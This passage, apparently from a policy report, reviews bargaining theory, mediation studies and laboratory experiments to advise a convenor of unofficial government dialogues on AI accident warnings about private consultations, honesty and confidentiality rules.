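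She could also set the compensation without asking either country anything, so neither would have a reason to lie. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that this method loses at most half of the possible gain if the median cost is below the median value. In the example, if she fixes the compensation at 1/2, the countries agree whenever *c* is below 1/2 and *v* is above it, and they get three quarters of the possible gain.

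| Scheme | When the countries agree | Share of all cases | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers are public | *v* is greater than *c* | 1/2 | All |
| Best voluntary scheme, or sealed offers in their best equilibrium | *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4 | 9/32 | 27/32 |
| Convenor fixes compensation at 1/2 | *c* is below 1/2 and *v* above it | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Go-between takes as large a cut as she can | *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

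In this example, the best scheme for asking about limits gains only 3/32 of the possible total over a sensible fixed proposal. To set the compensation sensibly, the convenor does need to know roughly what the numbers might be, and she may need consultations for that. But she would be asking what range is plausible, which is easier to answer honestly than "what is the least you would take?".

The bottom row of the table comes from Myerson and Satterthwaite's analysis of a broker who pays the seller less than she charges the buyer. To profit, she has to turn away agreements that would have benefited both the buyer and the seller. A dialogue convenor doesn't take a commission, but a host that wants something for itself from each agreement would have a similar effect.

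The limit also depends on the assumption that the countries' numbers could lie anywhere in a range. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile deal. Some political limits may be closer to this example than to a smooth range. If a government would either accept naming an official or refuse outright, a well-chosen proposal may work without losing any worthwhile deals.

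Mutual commitments may be easier too. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) finds that partners can divide a jointly owned asset without losing any of the gain if no partner owns too large a share. A partner who may end up either buying or selling has less reason to overstate or understate what the asset is worth to it. By analogy, a country that expects to receive warnings as often as it sends them has less reason to exaggerate how long it needs before sending one. The analogy is loose, and it fails if one country has far more AI developers and expects to do most of the reporting. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) relaxes a different assumption, about how the parties value money, and also finds cases where none of the gain is lost.

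### Passing on less than she knows

A go-between can do better than direct talks when harm would result if one side learned what the other had told the go-between. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models a dispute in which each side is privately either strong or weak. Fighting destroys part of what is in dispute. A strong side would rather fight a weak one than accept half, but it would rather accept half than fight another strong side.

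Suppose two sides are dividing 100 points, and a fight would destroy 20 of them. If the sides were equally matched, each would expect 40 points from a fight. If one were strong and the other weak, the strong side would expect 60 and the weak side 20. Each side has a 40 percent chance of being strong. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's strength would therefore expect 52 points from a fight, so it will reject an equal split of 50 points each unless it learns something that makes it more cautious.

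In this case the model's solution is for the mediator to meet each side alone, ask whether it is strong, and follow a rule that both sides know in advance:

- If both say they are weak, she proposes 50–50.
- If one says it is strong and the other says it is weak, she proposes 60–40 three times out of four, and 50–50 the fourth time.
- If both say they are strong, she proposes 50–50 three times out of eight. Otherwise she walks away and they fight.

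A strong side that receives a 50–50 proposal can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong, because the mediator may propose an equal split in either case. With these numbers, the two are equally likely. Fighting would bring the strong side 60 points against a weak opponent and 40 against a strong one, or 50 on average, so it accepts. If the mediator had told it that its opponent was weak, it would have insisted on 60.

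A weak side has no reason to bluff either. If it admits its weakness, it expects 47 points. If it claims to be strong, it gets 60 points from a weak opponent more often but risks a fight with a strong one, so it still expects 47. The threat to walk away removes the gain from bluffing, while the occasional equal split reduces how much a weak side loses by being honest.

Under this rule the sides fight in 10 percent of cases. If the sides in the model instead announce their strength directly to each other, a weak side that admits its weakness to a strong opponent always gets 40, with no chance of an equal split, so only a stronger threat will stop it bluffing. Two sides that both claim to be strong must then fight five times in six rather than five in eight, which raises the overall risk of a fight to about 13 percent. If the talks reveal nothing, the sides fight in at least 40 percent of cases.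 In this example, most of the reduction in fighting comes from the sides talking honestly, and the mediator adds a few percentage points.

With the same payoffs, the mediator improves on direct talks only if a side's chance of being strong is between one third and one half. If strong sides are rarer, direct talks do just as well, and if they are more common, even strong sides accept an equal split from the start. The mediator helps over a wider range of probabilities when fighting would be more destructive. Hörner and colleagues mainly compare mediation with direct talks in which both sides speak once, at the same time. They found that mediation also did better than some longer exchanges, but they could not rule out that a more elaborate form of direct talks would match it.

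A convenor's proposal should not let either side work out exactly what the other told her. In talks on AI, the strong side might be a government that believes it can manage without an agreement because its own monitoring is excellent. If the convenor reveals that the other government has no monitoring, the strong one may conclude that it can demand much more. This is another reason to offer several options instead of one.

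### Hidden willingness and hidden capability

In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two sides talking directly can reach any outcome they could reach through a mediator who carries information between them.

In their example, two countries are dividing something worth 1. Country 1 makes a single demand, and Country 2 accepts it or fights. Country 1 has a 40 percent chance of winning a war, which would cost it 0.1. A war would cost Country 2 either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only Country 2 knows which. Country 2 will always accept a demand of 0.5, but it will accept a demand of 0.9 only if its costs are high. Demanding 0.9 gives Country 1 more on average, 0.6, so it makes that demand despite a 50 percent chance of war.

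A mediator would like to prevent this by finding out Country 2's costs. But if Country 2 admits that its costs are high, Country 1 will demand 0.9 and leave it 0.1. If it claims that they are low, Country 1 will demand 0.5 and leave it 0.5. So a high-cost Country 2 lies to the mediator if her report would change the demand, and can safely tell her the truth only when her report would make no difference. This is true whichever side she favours, if any, and however many times she goes back and forth.

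Fey and Ramsay prove the general result under these conditions:

- Each side is uncertain about something that affects only the other's payoff, such as the other's costs of fighting.
- The mediator knows nothing about this except what the parties tell her, and she cannot check it.
- She can talk and make recommendations, but she cannot offer rewards, threaten punishments or change the bargaining procedure.
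- Either side can reject any settlement and fight instead.

The proof shows how two parties could replace the mediator. Each announces its costs and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, which gives them a random number that neither can rig alone. They use it to choose the settlement the mediator would have recommended, and treat any departure from that settlement as a breakdown.

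This doesn't work in the model of Hörner and colleagues because each side's strength affects what *both* would get from a fight. A strong side that learns its opponent is weak expects more from fighting, so it rejects the equal split. In Fey and Ramsay's model, a country that learns its opponent's costs expects the same from a war as before, so keeping it ignorant has no benefit. Both papers give this as the reason their results differ.

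A convenor should therefore separate two kinds of private information. Willingness is how much a party wants an agreement, or how much loss it would accept to avoid one. Nobody else can observe it, and a go-between who carries reports of it between the parties faces Fey and Ramsay's problem. Capability is what a party can do, such as how quickly its engineers can detect that a model has escaped. It often affects what the other side can expect too, and an outsider can sometimes check it. Revealing a capability may also harm the party, which gives it a reason to stay silent as well as to exaggerate.

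When a delegate says "Our ministry needs ten days," the ministry may need that time to confirm what happened, or the minister may need it to decide whether he can stand the embarrassment. The convenor can ask engineers how long confirmation takes and compare their answer with published reports of past accidents. She has only the delegates' word about the minister's embarrassment. Her question about an accident that their country had to explain abroad is useful partly because that case may have left a public record.

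Fey and Ramsay's result does not apply to a mediator who has independent knowledge. As an example, they cite the visit that Robert Gates, a senior American official, made to India and Pakistan during their crisis in 1990. He told both governments what US intelligence and war games suggested would happen if they fought, which neither could have learned from the other. A convenor of AI talks lacks that kind of intelligence, but she might commission a test of how long it takes to trace an escaped model and show both delegations the results.

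Some evidence suggests, but does not prove, that a mediator's independent knowledge matters. Fey and Ramsay analysed 688 international crises that began between 1937 and 1984. Arbitration and efforts to start negotiations had a statistically significant effect on whether a dispute ended, but mediators who acted as go-betweens before any outside fact-finding did not. The estimate for these go-betweens is positive but very imprecise, so their true effect could be as large as that of arbitration. Fey and Ramsay also cite a study by Burcu Savun, whose figures imply a 40 percent chance of success for well-informed mediators and about 1 percent for those without independent information.

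Savun measured a mediator's information about the parties by its diplomatic, trade and alliance ties with them. These ties also give a mediator influence, so influence may explain part of the difference. *Third Party Knowledge and Success in Civil War Mediation* (2020) reports that diplomatic knowledge of the parties also mattered in peace agreements from 1989 to 2005. None of this research covers talks between think tanks. On its own, it gives a convenor more reason to hire an engineer than to schedule another private meeting.

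A go-between can be worth having because she makes communication possible, even if she cannot make it more honest, and Fey and Ramsay do not conclude that go-betweens are useless. Some governments have no embassies in each other's capitals, and others could not admit at home that they were talking. Norway, for example, gave Israel cover for the secret talks that led to the Oslo accords.

### Why a biased go-between may be easier to believe

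Even a convenor who knows one side's true limit has to persuade the other side of it. Suppose she has good independent reasons to think B cannot go below ten days, and she advises A to accept ten. A's delegates may suspect she would give the same advice if B could accept three, because she wants an agreement and a concession from A would make one more likely.

Kydd shows that this suspicion can be rational. In his model, a mediator has information, which may be wrong, about whether one side is prepared to fight. She can pass it on to the other side, which then decides how much to offer. If she cares only about avoiding conflict, she will always say that the opponent is prepared to fight, because that would encourage a larger offer and make conflict less likely. The side she advises knows this, so it ignores her even when she is telling the truth.

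If a mediator shares some of one side's interests, that side has reason to believe her when she recommends a concession. She doesn't want them to give away more than they need to, so she would tell them if she thought the opponent was bluffing.

However, her bias must not be too strong. A mediator who hates every concession would say the opponent was bluffing even when she knew it would fight, so nobody should believe her reassurances. In the model, bias is useful only between a lower limit, which is above zero, and a fairly high upper limit. A mediator with exactly the same preferences as the side she advises is still within that range.

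Kydd illustrates the argument with two cases. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri didn't believe it. Haig later admitted that he sympathized with the British, so he would have had a reason to say that Britain would fight even if it were false. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin told Slobodan Milošević, the president of Yugoslavia, to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. Russia sympathized with Serbia, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms.

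The cases fit the theory, but they differ in many other ways. By June 1999, NATO had been bombing Yugoslavia for over two months, while British forces had not yet landed on the Falklands when Haig's envoy spoke. Kydd cites a dissenting account in which Russia's preferences no longer matched Milošević's and the threat of invasion was unimportant. He also cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises from 1918 to 1988, which found that a challenger did worse when the mediator was its ally. This fits the idea that friends are better at obtaining concessions, but an ally can also win them by threatening to withdraw its support.

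Paired hosts may each draft in favour of the delegation they know better, but the theory implies that each is also more credible when telling that delegation what the other side cannot accept. If the Chinese side really cannot accept a three-day deadline, the American host should tell the American delegation, because the same message from the Chinese host would sound like bargaining. But the American host probably knows less about China's limits. Kydd similarly observes that good mediators are rare because the ideal one favours the side she is advising but also has good information about its opponent.

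If the American host gets that information from her Chinese counterpart, the original problem returns. Kydd's mediator has independent information, as Gates did. Fey and Ramsay point out that if the mediator had to ask the opponent instead, the opponent would lie to her whenever she was credible. If she was not credible, the opponent could tell her the truth, but she could not pass it on convincingly.

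Writers who favour neutral mediators are usually concerned with an earlier stage, when parties may reject a mediator they consider biased or refuse to tell her anything. Kydd's argument is compatible with this, because a neutral convenor may find it easier to arrange meetings but harder to persuade anyone to make a concession. A convenor who only explains procedure and definitions loses little by being neutral.

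### What the models assume and unofficial dialogue lacks

In most of these models, a party knows its own preferences and doesn't change them, so the go-between only has to find out what they are. In talks on AI accidents, a government may never have considered how many days it would need, and its delegates may work out an answer because the convenor asked. Even an honest answer may therefore change a week later.

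Private meetings could be more valuable than the other models suggest. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) studies a mediator who meets the parties separately, helps each gradually discover what a settlement would be worth to it, and proposes the terms. It finds that such a mediator can always bring the parties to an efficient settlement, which a mediator using a one-off procedure cannot do. This is the best theoretical argument for consulting each side more than once. It applies to the accident-warning talks if the delegates are still learning what a warning system would do for them, but not if they arrive with a limit their ministry has already fixed.

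The models also treat each party as a single decision-maker. But a government has ministries that disagree, and it may have to defend an agreement to people at home who took no part in the talks. A lab has managers, researchers and investors. If B's foreign ministry would accept three days but its security service wants thirty, and nobody has settled the matter, B has no limit for the convenor to discover.

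Participants in unofficial talks can only estimate their governments' limits. A retired official may gain nothing from a proposal that favours her government, so she may have less reason to exaggerate. But she may still feel loyal to her country or want its officials to invite her back, and her estimate may be wrong. The convenor may therefore get answers that are more honest but less accurate than those in the models. If the convenor asks two or three members of a delegation separately, and they have not agreed on an answer beforehand, she can use the spread of their estimates to judge roughly how accurate they are.

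Finally, the schemes that reward honesty require a go-between who will stick to a rule. In the buyer-and-seller model, she has to turn down some agreements that she knows both sides would accept. In the example based on Hörner and colleagues, she has to walk away from five of every eight disputes between strong sides and let them fight. Hörner and colleagues argue that real mediators see the value of being able to quit, but concede that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks. Kydd is more sceptical, arguing that a human mediator who wants to prevent conflict cannot credibly promise to cause one after she has learned enough to avoid it.

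A think tank would find such a promise particularly hard to keep, because its funders usually want the dialogue to continue and may want a joint statement. The convenor can instead make a smaller promise by announcing that if both delegations tell her privately that they cannot move on a subject, she will drop it from the agenda and not look for a compromise. A delegation that exaggerates then risks losing a discussion it wanted. She has more reason to keep this promise if she expects to run the same dialogue every year, because delegations that saw her break it would be more likely to exaggerate the next time.

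## What mediation studies and laboratory experiments found

Mediators handle many disputes over jobs, children and money, and meet the parties separately in only some of them, so researchers can compare results with and without separate meetings. Economists have also paid students to bargain over points in a laboratory, with and without a go-between, to test whether people behave as the models of honesty and exaggeration predict.

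### Private meetings before a mediation

The main evidence on meetings held beforehand is still Swaab and Brett's study of 1,381 Dutch labour and family cases. Immediately after each mediation, the mediators filled in a questionnaire on how they had used private meetings, whether the parties had reached agreement, and how much conflict remained. Swaab and Brett separated relational conflict, which is how badly the parties get on, from goal conflict, which is how far they want incompatible things. A couple who part as friends but both want the house have little relational conflict and a lot of goal conflict.

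Across all the cases, settlement was more likely and relational conflict was lower when the mediator had met the parties separately beforehand, but goal conflict was no different.

The results seem more complicated when the purpose of the meeting is considered. The *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017), a review for the American Bar Association, gives them separately for family and labour disputes.

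| Purpose of the private meeting | Family disputes | Labour disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Build trust with each party | More settlements and less conflict | More settlements and less conflict, with a stronger effect |
| Get the parties to accept a settlement proposal | More settlements and less conflict | Fewer settlements and more conflict |

Across all the cases in the study, pressing proposals made no difference to settlement, because a gain in family disputes offset a loss in labour disputes. In the labour cases, pressing a proposal early was associated with worse results than holding no private meeting at all. Summaries of the study usually give only the overall result, so a convenor who relied on them might not realise that pressing a proposal early could do harm.

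The task force began with 91 articles and reports on what mediators do, and kept the 47 with usable data on results. Only two others dealt with meetings before the mediation. In one, a 2009 study of employment disputes, Swaab again found more settlements after trust-building meetings, but fewer settlements and more conflict of both kinds after meetings in which the mediator encouraged a proposal. This supports the Dutch labour result, although it comes from one of the same researchers and again relies on mediators' own ratings of conflict.

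The other study, by Hiltrop in 1985, is closer to what a convenor of AI talks would do. He found that disputes between unions and employers were more likely to settle when mediators had first met each side separately to explore the issues and the parties' attitudes. These mediators asked about substance, which goes beyond building trust but stops short of pressing a side to accept a proposal. They may not have asked anyone for an acceptance limit.

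A convenor can't tell from these findings how much a private meeting helps. Wissler gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and notes that the reviewed studies rarely reported sizes. In a sample as large as the Dutch one, a modest effect can be statistically significant. If half of the 1,381 mediations had included a private meeting beforehand, and about half of all cases had settled, a difference of five or six percentage points in the settlement rate would have been enough.

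### Private meetings during a mediation

Researchers know more about caucuses held during a mediation, because some researchers have observed them directly. For *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation*, Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy (1988) sent two observers to 51 hearings at a dispute centre in western New York. Trained volunteers mediated the disputes, which were mostly between neighbours, relatives, former lovers and co-workers. The observers coded speech as it happened, counting each uninterrupted stretch of up to 30 seconds as one unit.

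Two hearings ran so long that the recording device lost data. Mediators held private meetings in 32 of the other 49 hearings, and the comparisons use the 27 of these that had complete data on the disputants.

| What disputants did, per 100 units of speech | Joint session | Private meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Gave information | 47.8 | 54.6 |
| Offered a new proposal | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Asked a hostile question | 1.4 | 0.2 |
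| Swore or showed anger | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Criticised the other party's character | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Praised themselves | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| Made other persuasive arguments | 21.4 | 29.9 |

People were calmer in private and offered more ideas, but they also spent more time promoting their own case. Welton and colleagues thought that many of the claims people made in private were probably less than truthful, since nobody was there to contradict them, but could not check. They also cite earlier research in which mediators tended to recommend solutions that favoured whichever side had argued hardest.

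The evidence on new proposals is weaker than it looks in the table. When Welton and colleagues tested all their measures of problem-solving together, the difference between joint and private sessions was not statistically significant.

The extra information in private meetings came mostly towards the end of a hearing. In the last third, disputants gave information in 54 of every 100 units in private and 33 in joint session. In the first third, the rate was slightly higher in joint session, but the difference was not significant. This is a little discouraging for a convenor who plans to consult before the parties meet. However, few hearings had a private meeting that early, and people in joint session at that point were mostly telling their side of the story, which counts as giving a lot of information even if the other party has heard it before.

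The observers did not record what kind of information people gave, so the higher rate in private is not evidence that anyone revealed an acceptance limit. Some of the mediators believed that people were more willing to do so in private. *A preliminary investigation of caucuses in mediation* offers some support from videotapes, in which some disputants privately told the mediator their bottom line or facts they had not revealed in joint session. This shows that disputants sometimes state a bottom line in private, but not how often they do so or whether the bottom lines were true.

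The mediators also behaved differently in private. They spoke well of both sides' positions about equally often in joint sessions, but in private they spoke well of the complainant's position about three times as often as the accused person's, whichever of the two was in the room. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the complainants may have had better cases. Still, it fits the worry that paired hosts may each be even-handed in front of both delegations but less so when meeting with only one.

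Welton and colleagues could not report whether private meetings led to better outcomes, because many disputants refused to fill in questionnaires and were hard to reach months later. Welton, Pruitt and colleagues addressed this in a second study of 73 cases at two centres, *Antecedents and Characteristics of Caucusing in Community Mediation* (1992). They again found less direct hostility in private and more problem-solving between the disputant and the mediator, but no relationship between private meetings and either the chance of agreement or its quality. Wissler notes that their analysis allowed for how difficult each case was at the start.

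The rest of the American Bar Association review had similar findings. Private meetings with the mediator were generally associated with more settlements in disputes between unions and employers, but made no difference in other disputes. They may also have drawbacks. In a 2016 Maryland courts study of small civil cases, people who spent a larger share of the time in private meetings were more likely to complain that the mediator had pressured them to settle and controlled the decisions. They were also less satisfied with the outcome and more likely to return to court within a year to enforce it. The study covered both mediation and settlement conferences, so some of these complaints may be about the conferences, which are more forceful.

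### How mediators choose their cases

In all these studies of real disputes, the mediator decided whether to hold a private meeting. Private meetings will look worse than they are if mediators hold them mainly in difficult cases, and better than they are if mediators hold them mainly in easy ones.

Suppose mediators handle 100 easy disputes, of which 80 would settle without a private meeting, and 100 bitter ones, of which 40 would. Suppose also that a private meeting raises the chance of settlement by ten percentage points in any dispute. If the mediators hold private meetings in 20 of the easy disputes and 80 of the bitter ones, 58 of the 100 disputes with a meeting will settle, compared with 72 of the 100 without, so the meetings will appear to make settlement less likely.

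Private meetings can also appear to help when they do nothing. Suppose mediators hold these ineffective meetings in 80 easy disputes and 20 bitter ones. Then 72 of the disputes with a meeting will settle, compared with 48 of those without.

The New York mediators chose difficult cases for private meetings. In the first third of the hearings where they later used such meetings, disputants made twice as many persuasive arguments as in the other hearings and about a quarter as many new proposals. The 73-case study found no link between private meetings and agreement, but the meetings could still have helped if the researchers' adjustment for difficulty missed some of what the mediators had noticed.

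The Dutch mediators seem to have chosen differently. According to Swaab and Brett's abstract, the mediators were least likely to hold meetings beforehand when conflict was high, which would make the meetings look more effective than they were. But a published summary of the study reports that labour mediators held them more often when goal conflict was greater, and that only family mediators avoided them in more hostile cases. If the summary is right, selection would make private meetings look better than they were in family disputes and worse than they were in labour disputes. That could explain part of the difference in the results of pushing a proposal, but not why trust-building had a stronger effect in labour cases.

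Swaab and Brett tried to remove this bias by adjusting for the level of conflict before the mediation, as rated by the mediators. If the mediators gave those ratings on the questionnaire they filled in afterwards, they already knew how the case had ended, and those who had just seen a settlement may have remembered the parties as less hostile at the start than they were.

The same problem arises when comparing meetings by their purpose. A mediator may press a proposal early because she can see the parties heading for deadlock. Early pressing will then be correlated with failure even if it doesn't cause it. She may also misremember a meeting's purpose to fit the result, recalling after a settlement that she was building trust and after a breakdown that she was arguing about terms.

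Notes made at the time are less open to this kind of revision. *Inside the Caucus* (Klerman and Klerman, 2015) uses one mediator's notes on more than 400 employment disputes. Because the same mediator handled every case, differences in skill between mediators cannot distort comparisons among them, but the findings may not apply to other mediators.

Roselle Wissler and Art Hinshaw surveyed over 1,000 mediators in eight US states about how their mediations begin. They noted in *The Initial Mediation Session* (2021) that no earlier study had examined what happens when a mediation opens with separate meetings. In *Joint Session or Caucus?*, they then examined which features of the dispute, the mediator and the contacts beforehand were associated with a separate start. This helps researchers understand how cases are selected for separate starts, but a survey of mediators' choices cannot show the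 effects of those choices.

Experienced mediators do not agree either. A 2016 survey asked 205 American commercial mediators about the decline of joint opening sessions. A third thought the decline had a negative effect, 22 percent thought it had a positive effect, and the rest thought it had neither.

The usual remedy for selection bias is to assign private meetings at random. This would be possible, if awkward, in mediation, but there are too few AI dialogues for it to work there. Researchers would need about 770 dialogues, half with consultations beforehand, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the rate of agreement from 50 to 60 percent.

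### Honesty and agreement in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who gets a mediator and knows whether people lie to the mediator. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, used these advantages to test the model of Hörner and colleagues, in which a mediator keeps the peace by hiding part of what each side tells her. They ran 12 sessions with 12 people each, mostly undergraduates, who earned $28 on average.

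In each round, two players had to divide 100 points. The computer privately told each player whether they were strong or weak. If the players failed to agree, only 70 points remained. A strong player facing a weak one got all 70, while two players of equal strength got 35 each.

The players went through several versions of the game:

- In direct talks, each player told the other whether they were strong or weak, truthfully or not, and then made a demand. They could also stay silent.
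- With the computer mediator, they sent the same messages to a computer, which proposed a division or ended the talks. It followed the rule that works best in the model, and everyone could see the rule on a screen.
- With a human mediator, another participant received the messages and could propose whatever division seemed best from a short list, or end the talks.

In half of the sessions, each player had an even chance of being strong. In the other half, the chance was one in three.

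| | Direct talks | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it, even chance | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| Weak players who admitted it, one in three | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| Rounds ending in agreement, even chance | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| Rounds ending in agreement, one in three | 49% | 40% | 46% |

Weak players were about twice as likely to tell the truth to the computer as to their opponent. This is the best evidence that people are more honest with a go-between who keeps what they say confidential. But the extra honesty did not produce more agreement. In theory, the computer's rule could have produced agreement in 87.5 percent of rounds when players had an even chance of being strong, and in 78 percent when they had a one-in-three chance.

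The remaining lies directly caused some of the damage. The computer often ended the talks when both players claimed to be strong, so weak players' bluffs led it to end some talks that should have succeeded.

The bluffing also gave strong players a reason to reject fair proposals. In the sessions with an even chance, the computer proposed an equal split to half of the pairs in which both players claimed to be strong, and to three in eight of the pairs in which only one did. If everyone is truthful, a strong player who receives an equal split has a 3/7 chance of facing a weak opponent. Fighting would earn 70 points against a weak opponent and 35 against a strong one. At those odds, it would average 50 points, the same as accepting the split.

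Now suppose one weak player in five bluffs. Bluffers receive equal splits more often than honest weak players, so the chance that the opponent is weak rises to 4/9. Fighting is then worth 50.6 points on average, so a strong player should refuse the split. Once strong players expect each other to refuse, accepting becomes even less attractive, because it brings peace only with weak opponents, whom they could have beaten.

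Truthful strong players refused more than a third of the equal splits they were offered. They were more peaceful than the model predicts, since with so much lying they should have refused all of them. Most departures from the best strategy only slightly reduced the payoff of the person who made them, but together they eliminated the benefit of mediation.

A simpler rule would be less fragile. The mediator could always propose 70–30 when one player claims to be strong and the other weak, and propose an equal split to two strong players only one time in five. In theory, this would bring agreement in 80 percent of rounds instead of 87.5 percent, but strong players would have no reason to start refusing if a few others lied. A simpler rule would not make people truthful, however. The sessions with a one-in-three chance used a rule that also hid nothing, and agreement was no more common than in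 direct talks.

The human mediators did worst. Agreement was significantly less common with them than in direct talks, even though they earned the most when both players accepted their proposal. In games where each player had an even chance of being strong, the mediators ended the talks 36 percent of the time when both players claimed to be strong, while the computer's rule would have ended half of them. The mediators had some reason to quit, since they earned 40 points for ending the talks and only 20 for a rejected proposal. They were untrained students who met new players each round and had no reputation to protect, so professional mediators might do better.

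Casella and colleagues knew of only one other experiment, by Blume and colleagues in 2019, that tested a mediation scheme taken from theory. In that experiment, only one side had private information. Mediation again made people more truthful, and it also raised their earnings moderately, though by less than the theory allows.

Mediators with power get stronger results. Eisenkopf and Bächtiger's *Mediation and Conflict Prevention* (2013) reports an experiment on conflicts over shared resources, in which a mediator who credibly threatened to punish uncooperative behaviour usually achieved the outcome with the largest total gain. In a working paper on the same question, Eisenkopf reports similar results even when the mediator favoured one side or had no incentive to prevent the conflict.

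He also found that talking with the mediator increased cooperation even when she had no power to punish, a result that matters more for unofficial dialogue because think tanks cannot punish anyone. But when cooperation failed under those conditions, the losing side ended up with particularly little, perhaps because it had cooperated with an opponent who then took advantage. A delegation runs a similar risk if it shows flexibility because the convenor has reassured it.

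Experiments that imitate diplomacy more closely must give up some precision. *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) combined records of real crises with experiments on different styles of mediation. In the real crises, compromise was more common when there was a mediator. But governments choose whether to accept a mediator, and they may accept one when they are already prepared to compromise.

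### What applies to unofficial talks on AI

The delegations at the accident-warning talks have nothing to sign, so the most common measure in this research, whether the parties settled, has no direct equivalent. Relational conflict does have one, particularly in a dialogue that meets every year and depends on the same people coming back. The Dutch results on trust-building are therefore relevant, although delegates to a Track II workshop are rarely as hostile as a divorcing couple. If they are already polite to each other, a private meeting has less hostility to remove and will probably help less.

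The results on proposals give her reason to be cautious, but not a basis for prediction. Pressing a proposal beforehand went well in family disputes and badly in labour disputes. Nobody has established why, so she cannot know which kind of dispute an AI dialogue resembles. Even if she only asks about acceptance limits, a delegation may feel the question as pressure, especially if a draft with a number in it arrives two weeks later.

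A convenor can reasonably hope for more honest answers, but she can only partly copy the laboratory's conditions. The players knew their own strength for certain, while a retired official has to guess what her ministry would accept. The players also knew exactly what the computer would do with each answer. A convenor can come closer to this by announcing her rules before the first private meeting. The human mediators announced no rule, and weak players were less honest with them than with the computer.

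The laboratory players were also strangers who changed opponents every round. Delegates who return each year may become more frank if the convenor keeps her word, but they can also learn what their answers lead to and slant later answers accordingly. None of these experiments tested which effect is stronger.

Delegates probably talk up their own side in these private consultations too, because doing so requires only a listener and an absent opponent. When B's delegates are alone with the convenor, they may describe their own reporting system as excellent and A's as a way of gathering intelligence. She will learn more by asking how B's ministry handles an accident, which they know about, than by asking what A's real aims are. If they accuse A of something, she can treat the accusation as a sign of what worries them and not as a fact about A.

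A convenor can also gather evidence without running hundreds of dialogues. If the agenda has twelve items of similar difficulty, she can toss a coin for each one to decide whether to discuss it with both delegations in private beforehand. In the joint session, a colleague who does not know which items were discussed beforehand counts the new proposals and admissions of difficulty on each item, without noting who made them. The trust that delegates gain from a private conversation will also affect the other items, so the test measures only the added effect of discussing a particular subject in advance. Twelve items are too few to prove much, but she can add the counts from next year's meeting, and other convenors can add theirs.

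## Confidentiality and what leaks in spite of it

A convenor who wants frank answers usually promises to keep them confidential. Even if she keeps that promise, her next proposal may reveal a delegation's position. In talks on AI, a delegate can also reveal dangerous information without noticing.

### Four secrets

People who ask for confidentiality may want to hide that a consultation took place, who attended, what they said, or which of them said it. UNCITRAL (2021), the United Nations body that writes model rules for international trade, advises parties to a mediation to agree beforehand which of these matters they will keep confidential. The convenor of the accident-warning talks must also decide whether to hide each one from the public, the other delegation or the governments.

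She should not hide from B that she has met A. According to UNCITRAL, mediators may talk to one party alone but should tell the others they are doing so. If B's delegates learned by accident that she had spent half a day with A, they would wonder what else she had left out. Hiding the talks from outsiders is more common. The SCC Arbitration Institute's *Mediation Rules* (2025), which companies use for commercial disputes, forbid the parties and the mediator from disclosing that a mediation exists.

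Whether to disclose who attends is harder to decide. Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers consider keeping names from the public, because some people will attend only if they run no political risk. But people who attend in secret gain no public credit for working on safety, so a compromise is to announce only some of the names. Guest and colleagues think organisers neither could nor should hide the names from governments. Secrecy from the public can still matter even when governments know who is attending. The Johnson administration in the 1960s kept away from the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear arms, because it feared political attacks at home for dealing with communist sympathisers.

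### Why the Chatham House Rule does not fit a private meeting

Most organisers of unofficial talks rely on a rule from Chatham House, a London think tank, to govern how participants share what was said and who said it. Participants are "free to use the information received", but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or anyone else who took part.

The rule protects speakers by making each of them one of many possible sources. If 20 people attend a workshop and one of them later writes that "a participant thought three days would be enough", any of the 20 could have said it. But if the convenor tells A's delegates that "somebody I spoke to thought three days would be enough", they can tell that the remark came from B, because they know she has consulted only two delegations and they didn't say it themselves. They may not know which of B's delegates said it, but they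 care about B's position rather than the delegate's name.

The rule also leaves listeners free to use the information, and B's delegates want to be sure that nobody will use their limit against them. *The Chatham House Rule*, a stricter version from the Estonian think tank ICDS, also forbids participants to say that they received the information at that meeting. This doesn't help B either, since A's delegates can guess where the convenor heard it. Chatham House itself offers meetings "off the record" when its rule is not strict enough. A convenor can keep the rule for the joint session, where it protects delegates well against outsiders, but she needs a different one for the private meetings.

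### Share unless told not to, or withhold unless released

That rule has to settle what happens to a remark when the delegate who made it said nothing about whether it was secret.

Under the Model Law that UNCITRAL (2018) wrote for countries to adopt, a mediator may pass on the substance of what one party told her unless that party specifically asked her to keep it confidential. Under the mediation rules that UNCITRAL adopted in 2021, the *Règlement de médiation de la CNUDCI* (2022), the mediator instead keeps the information to herself unless the party agrees to share it or says that it isn't confidential. The SCC Arbitration Institute also requires a party's authorisation. Experts haven't settled on one default, though. In its notes on mediation, also from 2021, UNCITRAL still gives sharing as its example of what parties might agree.

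Jerome (2017), who has mediated more than 12,000 cases, reports in *The case for private caucus* that many mediators share by default, which lets them judge what would help the other side. He himself advises passing on only the proposals that a party has specifically authorised.

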